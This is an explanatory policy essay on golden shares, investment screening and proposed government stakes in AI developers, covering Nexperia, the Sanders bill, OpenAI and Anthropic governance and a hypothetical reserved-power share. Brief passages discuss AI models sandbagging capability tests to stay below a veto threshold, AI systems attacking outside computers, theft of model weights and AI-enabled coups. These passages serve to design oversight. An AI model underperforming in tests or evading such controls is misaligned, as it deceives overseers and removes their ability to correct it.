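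### Nexperia and the Dutch government

The Dutch government could not use investment screening against Nexperia in 2025 because there was no acquisition to review. Wingtech had taken control in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general screening law. Nexperia had been in voluntary talks with the government about economic security since late 2023. Then, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister, Vincent Karremans, learned that its chief executive was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned.

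On 30 September 2025 Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. It let him block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future as a Dutch and European business. For up to a year, the company could not make significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, though normal production could continue. In a second *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated 19 November, he denied that the state had taken control and described its role as supervisory. The order in effect gave him a temporary golden share with a very long list of reserved matters, without the agreement of the company or its owner.

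Separately from the minister's order, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, after some of Nexperia's directors asked it to investigate the company. It also appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, as the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains, but it has lost its majority of the votes. The court kept these measures in place when it ordered a full investigation in February 2026, and said that the minister's order had played no part in its decision.

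China reacted on 4 October 2025 by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Most of the company's silicon wafers come from Germany and Britain, but many go to China for cutting, packaging and testing. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after China had begun allowing exports again. Even under the suspension, Nexperia had to tell him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

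The dispute has continued without the order. Wingtech sued in China for about 8 billion yuan in damages, and a court there froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). Nexperia had already lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that this led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion in a year when revenue was $2.04 billion. In November 2026 the court-appointed director and the administrator began asking investors whether they wanted a majority or minority stake, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026).

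Karremans says that Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have left Europe if he had not issued his order. The court's findings make his concern about the chief executive more credible because the court reached its doubts independently, though it has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement. The order and the court's measures came within days of each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage each caused. The minister had power over decisions made in the Netherlands, but he could not make the Chinese factories ship anything. When a company depends on plants in another country, that country's government can also block its operations.

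### Screening and golden shares compared

The table compares a typical golden share with the three statutory systems that most resemble one.

| | Golden share | British screening | Italian golden power | Dutch order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision on the list | An acquisition | An acquisition or a listed resolution | A threat to the supply of essential goods |
| Domestic buyers | Depends on the articles | Covered | Covered in some sectors | No purchase needed |
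| Decisions inside the company | Those on the list | Only through conditions on a deal | Listed resolutions, and conditions | Any that may cause harm |
| Duration | Until it expires or the holder gives it up | One review, though conditions can last for years | One review, though conditions can last for years | At most a year |
| Protection against abuse | The articles and company law | Deadlines, published orders and judicial review | Deadlines and courts | A right to object, and the courts |

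Screening fails when a company does something dangerous without selling anything. An AI developer could move its research abroad, publish its model weights or give up its safety work, and the British government would have no acquisition to review. A golden share could cover all three if its terms included them. But a government can hold one only in a company that agreed to issue it or that the government owned when it wrote the articles of association. Most AI developers have never met either condition, while a screening law can apply to all of them.

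Screening also covers some transactions that a golden share may miss. The British government can call in purchases of assets, including intellectual property, for review. This power probably covers licensing a reactor design, which may fall outside Rolls-Royce's rules on disposals, and it could also cover a purchase of model weights.

If a screening law covers only foreign buyers, the government has to rely on competition law when the danger comes from a domestic buyer. CFIUS could not stop an American billionaire from buying an American AI developer. Britain could review a British buyer's purchase of a British developer, and some of its final orders in 2025/26 involved British buyers. A special share like the one in Rolls-Royce would not help against a domestic buyer.

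The difference in duration matters most when an owner changes its behaviour. A government that clears a buyer without conditions usually has no further say, even if the buyer abandons its plans the next year. Golden shares avoid this problem, but they can remain in force after they are no longer needed, and the uncertainty costs investors money. Conditions that expire unless the government renews them would be a compromise, since officials would have to explain at each renewal why the risk remained.

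Screening statutes generally protect companies from abuse better than golden shares do. A minister who screens a deal must meet deadlines and can be challenged in court, whereas the holder of a golden share often need not explain a refusal. The protection is weakest on the most important question, whether a deal really threatens national security. British judges defer to ministers on this question, and American courts cannot review the president's finding.

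Courts can still restrain a government, as one did in Italy. In April 2025 the Italian government used its golden power to impose conditions on the bank UniCredit's bid for its rival Banco BPM, including limits on how far UniCredit could reduce Banco BPM's lending relative to its deposits. In July an administrative court struck out some of the conditions, and the European Commission warned that they might break EU law. UniCredit dropped the bid later that month and blamed the uncertainty over the golden power, so the remaining conditions and the delay had the same effect as a formal veto.

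## Proposals for government stakes in AI developers

Investment screening gives officials no say over an AI developer whose ownership does not change. Since June 2026, a senator, the president and one of the largest AI developers have each suggested that the American public should own part of these companies. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) examines which forms of ownership would redistribute the gains from AI and which would strengthen public oversight. Of the American proposals, only the senator's would clearly give the government power over the companies as well as money.

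### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Bernie Sanders announced on 2 June and introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of every class, even if the company's charter did not allow the issue. The tax would apply to companies with receipts of more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This would include chipmakers as well as developers.

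The fund's right to half of every class of shares matters because founders often hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 500 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 100 million special shares with ten votes each. The founder has two thirds of the 1.5 billion votes. After the tax, there are 3 billion votes. The fund has half of them, and the founder has one third.

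With exactly half the votes, the fund could defeat any resolution but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. But turnout is rarely complete. If the private holders in the example cast 1.3 billion of their 1.5 billion votes, the fund would have 54% of the votes cast. Under Delaware's default rule, each board seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, so the fund could fill the whole board. The bill requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as its shares allow. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a more modest role, in which the managers would "block decisions that hurt the American people" and push for helpful policies.

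An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The bill would also remove the conflict of loyalty that government-appointed directors usually face. It would require the fund's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and would bar lawsuits against them for doing so. The OECD's guidelines recommend nearly the opposite, that no director should represent a particular group.

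Two of the bill's clauses may not work as Sanders intends. One forbids the commission from casting votes that coordinate, or have the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct of rival companies. If the commission used its votes at several developers to postpone a type of model it thought dangerous, a shareholder could argue that it had violated this clause. The clause has no exception for safety, so the commission might be least able to act when a danger was common to the whole industry. Another clause requires annual reports on what commissioners do as company directors, but the bill bars company directors from being commissioners. The reports may therefore not cover the people who actually sit on the boards.

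The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists only one sponsor. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

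### OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed the idea before Sanders did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials, and that in April he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI produces. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares.

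Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks about a government stake in OpenAI as very preliminary. OpenAI wants other developers to give the government similar stakes, and households might receive the benefit through Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that a 2025 law created. The reports mention no votes, board seat or veto. Axios expects that a deal would need a new act of Congress, unlike the government's purchase of Intel shares, which used CHIPS Act money.

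Another Axios article, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $150 billion, or a one-time amount of roughly $440 for each American.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported national wealth funds with stakes in AI. It has also proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. But it has not matched OpenAI's offer, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Sanders's bill accurately cites both companies as supporters of a wealth fund, but OpenAI's reported offer is a tenth of what the bill would take, and Anthropic's support for the idea does not commit it to anything.

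Donald Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and called the idea a "partnership". Asked about OpenAI and Anthropic in October, he told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

By late November Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. He said on television that he "would have loved" one but did not want the government to face a lawsuit over insider trading, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The next day he said it was "probably not too late". White House officials told the news site Semafor on 1 December that he was serious, though he had not raised it with the company. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against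 It* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that Nvidia did not need government aid. Trump has not described terms for any of these stakes.

| Proposal | Money | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each company's shares | Half | As many as the votes can win | No separate veto, but half the votes can defeat any resolution |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of its shares | None reported | None reported | None reported |
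| Trump's remarks | A stake of unstated size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's policy ideas | Wealth funds and capital accounts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these proposals is a golden share. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Britain launched a £500 million venture fund for AI start-ups in 2026, and Chinese state funds already own shares in developers such as DeepSeek.

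### What Washington gets without shares

The US government already influences AI companies without owning shares in them. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. By July, according to Axios, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, through a process that Altman called less than "optimal". A golden share covering model releases would give a minister much the same power.

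The government also collects money without owning shares. Under a January 2026 rule, it receives part of the proceeds when companies sell certain AI chips to China, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* explains. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he lost the post over alleged misconduct. Mint reports that the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return, and Trump said he "felt very strongly about it". U.S. Steel's golden share does not give its holder the right to choose that company's chief executive.

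This influence costs nothing and works quickly, but it has no written limits. A developer cannot look up which decisions the White House expects to approve, or appeal if it disagrees. The public cannot rely on it either, because a voluntary review protects nobody if a company stops cooperating or a president loses interest.

### Sharing the wealth

Sanders argues that AI developers built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result. His office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% of its value each year could give every American more than $1,000 annually. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes.

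Finding the cash would be difficult. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, because private shareholders own the other half. OpenAI's internal documents project a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Until the companies make far larger profits, the fund would have to pay much less or sell shares after all.

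A tax can share the gains without making the government a shareholder. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) recommends taxation for this reason, and favors keeping the sharing of wealth separate from the control of companies. Shares have an advantage over a tax on profits, since a company can become very valuable before it makes any, but Congress could tax something other than profits. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by Greg Casar, that would tax large AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that models process. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Sharing the wealth is therefore a reason for a tax or non-voting shares, but a weak reason for the votes and board seats in Sanders's bill.

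Any stake also makes the government an investor in companies it regulates. If delaying a model for three months cut the value of a $3 trillion developer by 2%, or $60 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $3 billion by ordering the delay. A government with half the shares would lose $30 billion. Washington already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it takes 21% of their profits in tax. But the tax applies to every company, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in companies to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Equal stakes in every developer, which Altman and Sanders both favour, would remove the reason to prefer one company, but officials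 would still have a reason to be lenient with all of them.

This conflict is strongest in Sanders's bill because voters would receive the payments. If the commission slowed the industry and the fund lost a fifth of its value, each American would get about $200 less a year.

The charge of cronyism applies mainly to voluntary deals. LPE Project, a left-wing legal site, calls them corruption in which companies give Trump shares so that he will stall regulation. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move". Altman says he wants Americans to share in the benefits, though he may also have political motives. Trump's own investments add to the suspicion. His latest disclosure shows purchases of up to $265,000 of Nvidia shares in September, though the White House says that outside managers make the trades.

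Under the Sanders bill's safeguards, commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, still expects a government shareholder to protect established and well-connected companies. The bill at least sets out its rules in advance, whereas Intel's directors had days to accept terms that officials had written.

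### Controlling dangerous decisions

The case for control is that a few executives now make decisions that could harm everybody. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Voting is an awkward way to do this, because shareholders do not normally vote on model releases and a board may not either. The fund's directors would first have to get the board to reserve such decisions for itself. They would then have an advantage over the White House's review, because they could also examine safety budgets and the company's internal use of powerful models before any release.

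David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style system of social control. This is a serious objection to giving the government half the votes, because a commission that can stop a dangerous model can also push for one that helps officials monitor citizens. The bill spreads power among seven people from at least two parties, but one president could appoint all seven in a single term. DeHaven warns in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) of a "ratchet effect", in which each administration inherits the stakes and uses them for its own ends.

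The American Action Forum also argues that government directors would slow innovation. Sanders could answer that the purpose is to slow dangerous work, but two of his provisions would slow safe work just as much. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If a developer raised $10 billion from investors, $5 billion of the gain in the company's value would go to the fund, at the existing private shareholders' expense. The "one-time" tax would therefore apply again whenever a company sold new shares. The bill would also give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate from their AI businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and their AI businesses would lose the support of the rest of the group.

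Government stakes may also give companies influence over the state. Schneier on Security argues that the Norwegian wealth fund's oil shares have not made oil companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. It says the same of American public pension funds, whose duty to earn money overrides their other aims. Sanders's bill addresses the problem with pension funds by letting public goals come before profit, but its annual payments to every voter would still make the country depend on AI companies' share prices.

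Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) instead proposes placing a senior national security officer inside each critical company, arguing that no office in Washington can watch every shipment and partnership. Its own example, Nvidia, shows how easily a company could weaken such a post. In May 2026 Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, and the chief executive's team reviewed compliance risks. The board later promised that a new compliance chief would report to the directors, but within a week it had both that officer and the new national security leaders reporting to the chief executive.

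## Designing reserved powers over an AGI developer

None of the American proposals for AI companies is a golden share, so the design below is an illustration that nobody has proposed. A Delaware company building AGI issues one share of a new class, Class G, to a public holder. The holder receives no dividends and cannot sell the share. It can veto four kinds of action, receives regular information about the company's models, and can order a short pause in an emergency.

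### What Delaware law allows

Section 102 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter limit the powers of the company, its directors and its shareholders, as long as the limits do not conflict with state law. Most charter provisions may depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly states how those facts affect them. A charter can therefore require consent to use a model once a named laboratory finds that the model has passed a threshold.

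Section 141 of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter to let one class of shares elect its own directors and to give those directors more votes than the others. Only that class can remove such a director without cause. A government that held the class would therefore have a safer board seat than in Britain, where ordinary shareholders can vote out any director.

To amend a Delaware charter, the board must normally propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a class also votes separately if the change would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights". Reed Smith's *No express right, no class vote* explains that a Delaware judge, in cases about Fox and Snap, limited this protection to rights expressly set out in the charter. The drafters should therefore write each veto as an express right of the Class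 G share and extend it to mergers, as in U.S. Steel's charter.

A company can also grant consent rights by contract, but the law on this is newer. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that gave Ken Moelis, the chief executive of the investment bank Moelis & Co., a veto over most of its decisions. The state legislature responded with section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which lets a company promise its current or future shareholders that it will not take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body.

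The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*, it held that the agreement was at most voidable, meaning valid unless someone challenged it in time, and that the challenge to its 2014 terms came too late. The court reasoned, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The judges did not decide whether the terms were valid, and Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that shareholders may still challenge particular uses of them.

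The new section may also reach contracts that do not look like shareholder agreements. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery applied it to a chief executive's employment contract, according to *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026). A government that owns a share and also signs a supply contract with consent rights should expect the argument that the section covers that contract too.

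A contract clause that contradicts the charter is unenforceable, and a breach of contract leads only to contract remedies. A charter can make a forbidden act void, but charters are public. The design therefore puts the vetoes, the pause and the expiry date in the charter, and the inspection procedures, security rules and addresses of computing sites in a confidential contract.

The company would still have to agree to issue a golden share. The U.S. government had leverage over U.S. Steel because a foreign buyer needed government approval, which an American-owned AI developer may never need. Section 152 of the Delaware Code lets a company issue shares in return for any benefit, so the government could offer land, electricity permits or a supply contract. If the charter already lets the board create new series of preferred shares, the directors could issue the share without asking the shareholders.

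### The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading developers already have special shares, but no government holds them. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit.

OpenAI took this form in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a separate class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the directors. Delaware's attorney general described the terms when she decided not to oppose the restructuring. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model even if the model is within the company's risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the shareholders' profits.

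The arrangement has two weaknesses. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the attorney general required only that, within a year, at least two foundation directors not sit on both. The foundation's wealth depends on the company's value. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation of the time, so stopping a profitable release could cost it a great deal.

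Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust's Class T shares let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust also gets advance notice of certain major changes. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. British special shares are designed to prevent this kind of change.

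Both shares work mainly through the choice of directors, which gives their holders influence over every decision the board makes, whereas a veto covers only listed matters. But replacing a board is slow, and a holder that disagrees with one decision may not want to dismiss the people who made it. A government that wanted a Class G share in either company would normally need the board to propose it, so the foundation or the trust could help decide whether the government got one.

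### Four reserved matters

| Reserved matter | What it covers | If the holder misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | A merger, a sale or exclusive licence of the leading models, or any new holder with 15% of the votes | The company may go ahead |
| Moving weights or computing sites abroad | Any copy of a covered model's weights that leaves the listed sites, including publication, and any training site in another country | Consent counts as refused |
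| Amending the mission | The public benefit in the charter and the rules for enforcing it | Consent counts as refused |
| Training or using a system above the threshold | Training, release, and use inside the company | The company may go ahead |

The rule on control covers buyers of any nationality because an American owner could also abandon the company's safety work. Delaware law does not let a company restrict the transfer of existing shares without their owners' agreement. The design therefore lets anyone buy shares, but a new holder cannot vote the portion of its stake above 15% without consent. Existing large shareholders are exempt.

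Model weights need a separate rule because a company can lose control of them without selling anything. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts them with nuclear technology because people can distribute weights worldwide within hours. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The holder can reconsider a merger and seek a sale, but it cannot recall released weights, so a missed deadline should not count as consent to their release.

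The mission belongs on the list because a director who votes against a profitable but dangerous project can defend her vote by citing the public benefit in the charter. Her defence would be weaker if shareholders could reduce that benefit to a vague commitment to progress.

The capability threshold is the hardest clause to write because a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it begins, but finds out what the model can do only later. The design therefore requires notice and testing for any planned run above a computing limit, and consent when a government laboratory finds that a model can, for example, complete a month of skilled AI research without human help. The laboratory revises the tests every year because a figure fixed in the charter would soon be out of date.

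The list leaves out prices, wages, the choice of chief executive and the content of model outputs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state shareholder should have no special power over model outputs, and that safety rules should come from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts, not from shareholder pressure.

He is right that a law is better, because it would bind every developer on the same terms. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier AI, an order to share safety test results with the government, is no longer in force. The review that Trump set up in 2026 is voluntary. A golden share is a reasonable substitute until Congress acts, and it should lapse when a licensing law covers the same four matters.

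### Information, reasons and expiry

The holder needs its own right to information so that the government's director need not choose between the ministry and the company. Under the contract, the company keeps a register of every copy of a covered model's weights and gives 30 days' notice of a training run above the computing limit. It reports monthly how much computing its own staff and AI systems use, and reports any suspected theft within 24 hours. Inspectors with security clearance work at the computing sites and can read access logs without asking. Employees may report to them directly.

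The rest of the procedure adapts the conditions that led the European Court of Justice to uphold Belgium's special rights. The holder has 20 working days to decide and can extend this once by another 20. It may refuse only if the action would create a serious risk of mass harm, let model weights reach a hostile state or criminals, or defeat the company's mission. It must give written reasons.

Section 151 of the Delaware Code helps enforce the government's duty to give reasons for a refusal. It lets a share's rights depend on outside events, so the charter can provide that a refusal without reasons has no effect. The company could then ask a Delaware judge whether its charter allows it to proceed, and the judge would not have to order the government to do anything. A federal agency might still insist that a federal court hear the case.

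The judge decides whether the evidence reasonably supports the refusal. If the evidence is secret, lawyers with security clearance see it on the company's behalf. The *Ralls* ruling guarantees a company access only to the unclassified evidence.

The same section lets a company redeem a share when a specified event happens. The Class G share expires after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. The vote takes place a year before expiry, because otherwise the company could postpone a dangerous project in the hope that the veto would end.

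### Choosing the holder

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| President | Can decide in minutes | Could use the veto for personal or party ends |
| Department | Has cleared staff and intelligence | May also be the company's customer or regulator |
| Independent agency | Several members must agree and record their votes | Slower, and a president may try to fill it with allies |
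| Several states | One government cannot easily misuse it | Disagreement, and wider access to secrets |
| Non-profit body | Outside the government's control | Little intelligence and no power to enforce |

U.S. Steel's charter gives its consent right to Trump by name. Giving the right to one person allows the fastest decisions, but at an AGI developer that person could veto decisions about what may become the most powerful technology in the country. A department would have more expertise, but it might have a conflict of interest. The Defense Department, for example, might approve a risky model because it wanted to use it. Kalash recommends keeping public stakes away from any ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI.

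An independent agency is the best single holder of the reserved powers. The commission in Sanders's bill has seven members, but one president could appoint all of them in a single term. If one seat fell vacant every 18 months, a president would fill at most three in four years, and each member would serve for ten and a half years. This safeguard would work only if the courts uphold limits on a president's power to dismiss commissioners.

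How well joint ownership by several states works depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments hold the share together, and each would independently refuse one request in ten. They will block about 41% of requests if any one of them can veto, about 8% if a refusal needs two governments, and under 1% if it needs three. At Airbus, one objection from France or Germany is enough to make all three state shareholders vote against a change in the articles. That works because such changes are rare. An AI developer would need consent much more often, so requiring two of the five governments to block a request is a better rule.

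A joint share gives foreign governments a veto over an American company, which Washington is unlikely to accept unless it gets something in return. The governments could start with a joint veto over the movement of model weights, since a transfer to one country affects the security of the others.

A non-profit holder is most useful as a second safeguard. In this design, a body like Anthropic's trust chooses most of the directors, the agency holds the vetoes and appoints one director, and neither can change the other's rights.

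### A foreign bid and a secret transfer

Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 10% of the company and offers to buy another 20% from early investors. Under the change-of-control rule, the fund cannot vote more than 15% of the shares without consent, and the agency has time to consult intelligence officials. CFIUS would probably review the purchase as well, so the golden share adds more protection against a dangerous American buyer than against a foreign one.

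The clause fails if the fund gains influence without shares, for example by lending the company $20 billion on conditions or becoming its main supplier of computing. It also leaves a gap in insolvency, because a bankruptcy judge may sell assets to repay creditors and might not treat the government's refusal as decisive. Kalash suggests that a state which supports a developer should negotiate rights in advance to keep critical public services running, and have safety documents or essential model infrastructure placed in escrow.

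A secret transfer of weights is much harder to stop. The charter forbids the company to send them abroad without consent, but executives who intend to break the rule will not ask for consent. If someone steals the weights, there is no company decision to veto. Declaring the transfer void would not remove the recipient's copy.

Here the inspectors and the register matter more than the veto. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in less than half an hour. If the contract limits all traffic out of the site to 100 megabits a second, the same transfer takes about 44 hours. Text answers to customers need little capacity, so such a limit may be practical, and it would give inspectors time to notice a theft. It does not protect against someone carrying out a storage device or stealing a smaller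 model trained to imitate the large one.

### Internal use and emergencies

A developer can do dangerous things with a model that it never releases. For example, it might use thousands of copies to design the next model with little human supervision. Research managers can decide to do this without the board or a shareholder vote, so most golden shares would not apply, and the government's director might not hear of it. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can halt releases, but that power does not clearly cover internal use.

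The Class G share covers internal use because its list of what requires consent names an action rather than a board decision. Delaware law allows this because a charter can limit the company's powers. Once the laboratory finds that the model has passed the threshold, the company needs consent to use it, no matter who in the company gave the order.

This protection depends on timing. If testing takes three weeks, the researchers may already have used the model for three weeks when the results arrive. They could also increase their use so gradually that no single step looks important, which is why the company has to report total computing every month. The most serious failure would be a model that performs worse in tests than in real work, because the company would report that the model was below the threshold and the veto would never take effect.

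Some decisions cannot wait 20 working days. If an AI system begins attacking outside computers on a Saturday night, the agency needs to stop it within hours, and a veto would not help because the company has not asked to do anything. Section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a charter give some of the board's powers to other people, so the charter authorises an agency duty officer to suspend a covered system for 72 hours. The order lapses unless three commissioners confirm it within a day.

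The law transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so the officer might owe loyalty to both the company and the public. To reduce this conflict, the charter should list preventing mass harm among the proper reasons for a pause. Delaware law would also allow the government's director to have nine votes on a pause and the other eight directors one each, but a director may be harder to reach at night than a duty officer.

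Emergencies can also require the company to act quickly. Shutting down a system, isolating it or repairing a security flaw never needs consent. Releasing a powerful model to defend hospitals against a cyberattack might need consent, which the duty officer can grant for 72 hours.

The pause fails if the company's staff refuse to carry it out, because a court order to enforce it would probably take a day or more. *Who Can Say No?* describes how control over frontier AI is spread across the model, the computers, the applications and their deployment, with no organisation holding all of it. A separate contract could help by obliging the data centre's owner to cut off the system on the officer's instruction, though stolen or published copies would continue to run elsewhere.

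### A government that wants the system for itself

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader or have hidden loyalties, and about exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Both heads of state and company executives could pose this danger.

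A golden share could make it easier for a president to obtain a model for his own use. If he controlled the agency holding the share, he could refuse to approve a profitable model until the company gave his office a private version. He would cite a risk of mass harm, and the dispute might never reach a judge, because a company that needs approval every few months has reason to give in. Intel's directors accepted the government's terms within days, although they had heard that they could refuse.

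The design has several defences. The share gives no right to use the company's models or to demand changes in them. The agency must give reasons for any refusal, and it publishes each member's vote. The charter also forbids the company to supply any government body with a covered model that follows one official's private instructions or leaves no record for auditors. Changing that rule requires the consent of both the agency and the trust, so a captured agency could not remove it alone.

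None of this would stop a government willing to ignore the courts and send soldiers to the data centre. A government may not need to go that far. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that the US government had Anthropic block models and OpenAI limit a release, though it owned shares in neither company. The design is worth having if it replaces some of this informal pressure with written limits. Without the published votes and the second lock, it would mostly give an abusive government another way to apply pressure.

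### Nationalisation and joint projects

Some writers expect governments to want much more than a veto. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the United States could create a national project by nationalising developers, starting a separate government project or forming a public-private partnership. Government control can also grow without a formal takeover, which some call soft nationalisation. Kalash includes equity stakes, subsidies, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes in this category, and concludes that soft nationalisation has already begun. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that a government could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban private projects without taking over any company.

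*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that centralisation may be crucial if the state is to keep its monopoly on violence. A company with AGI might become more powerful than the government that holds its golden share, and the company's charter protects the public only while it obeys the courts. The Harvard Law Review comment on U.S. Steel, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, argues that golden shares suit foreign acquisitions of moderate risk, because government involvement in a company may not remove the most serious dangers. By that reasoning, AGI may be too dangerous for a golden share.

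Full government control also carries risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless national project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the concern that whoever ran such a project could use it to undermine democracy, and that other countries would expect to be its targets. A veto lets a government stop some dangerous work without giving it control of AGI, and a golden share that expires is easier to undo than a nationalisation.

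The same paper proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. It judges projects by whether they would be legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, hard to misuse and feasible, and predicts that the partnership would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a private one. A golden share in an existing developer would probably be easier to arrange, but it would leave daily security to the company. If Washington alone held the share, other countries might still treat the developer as an American national project. A share held jointly with allies would give them some protection against that, and they could later buy ordinary shares if they wanted a partnership.

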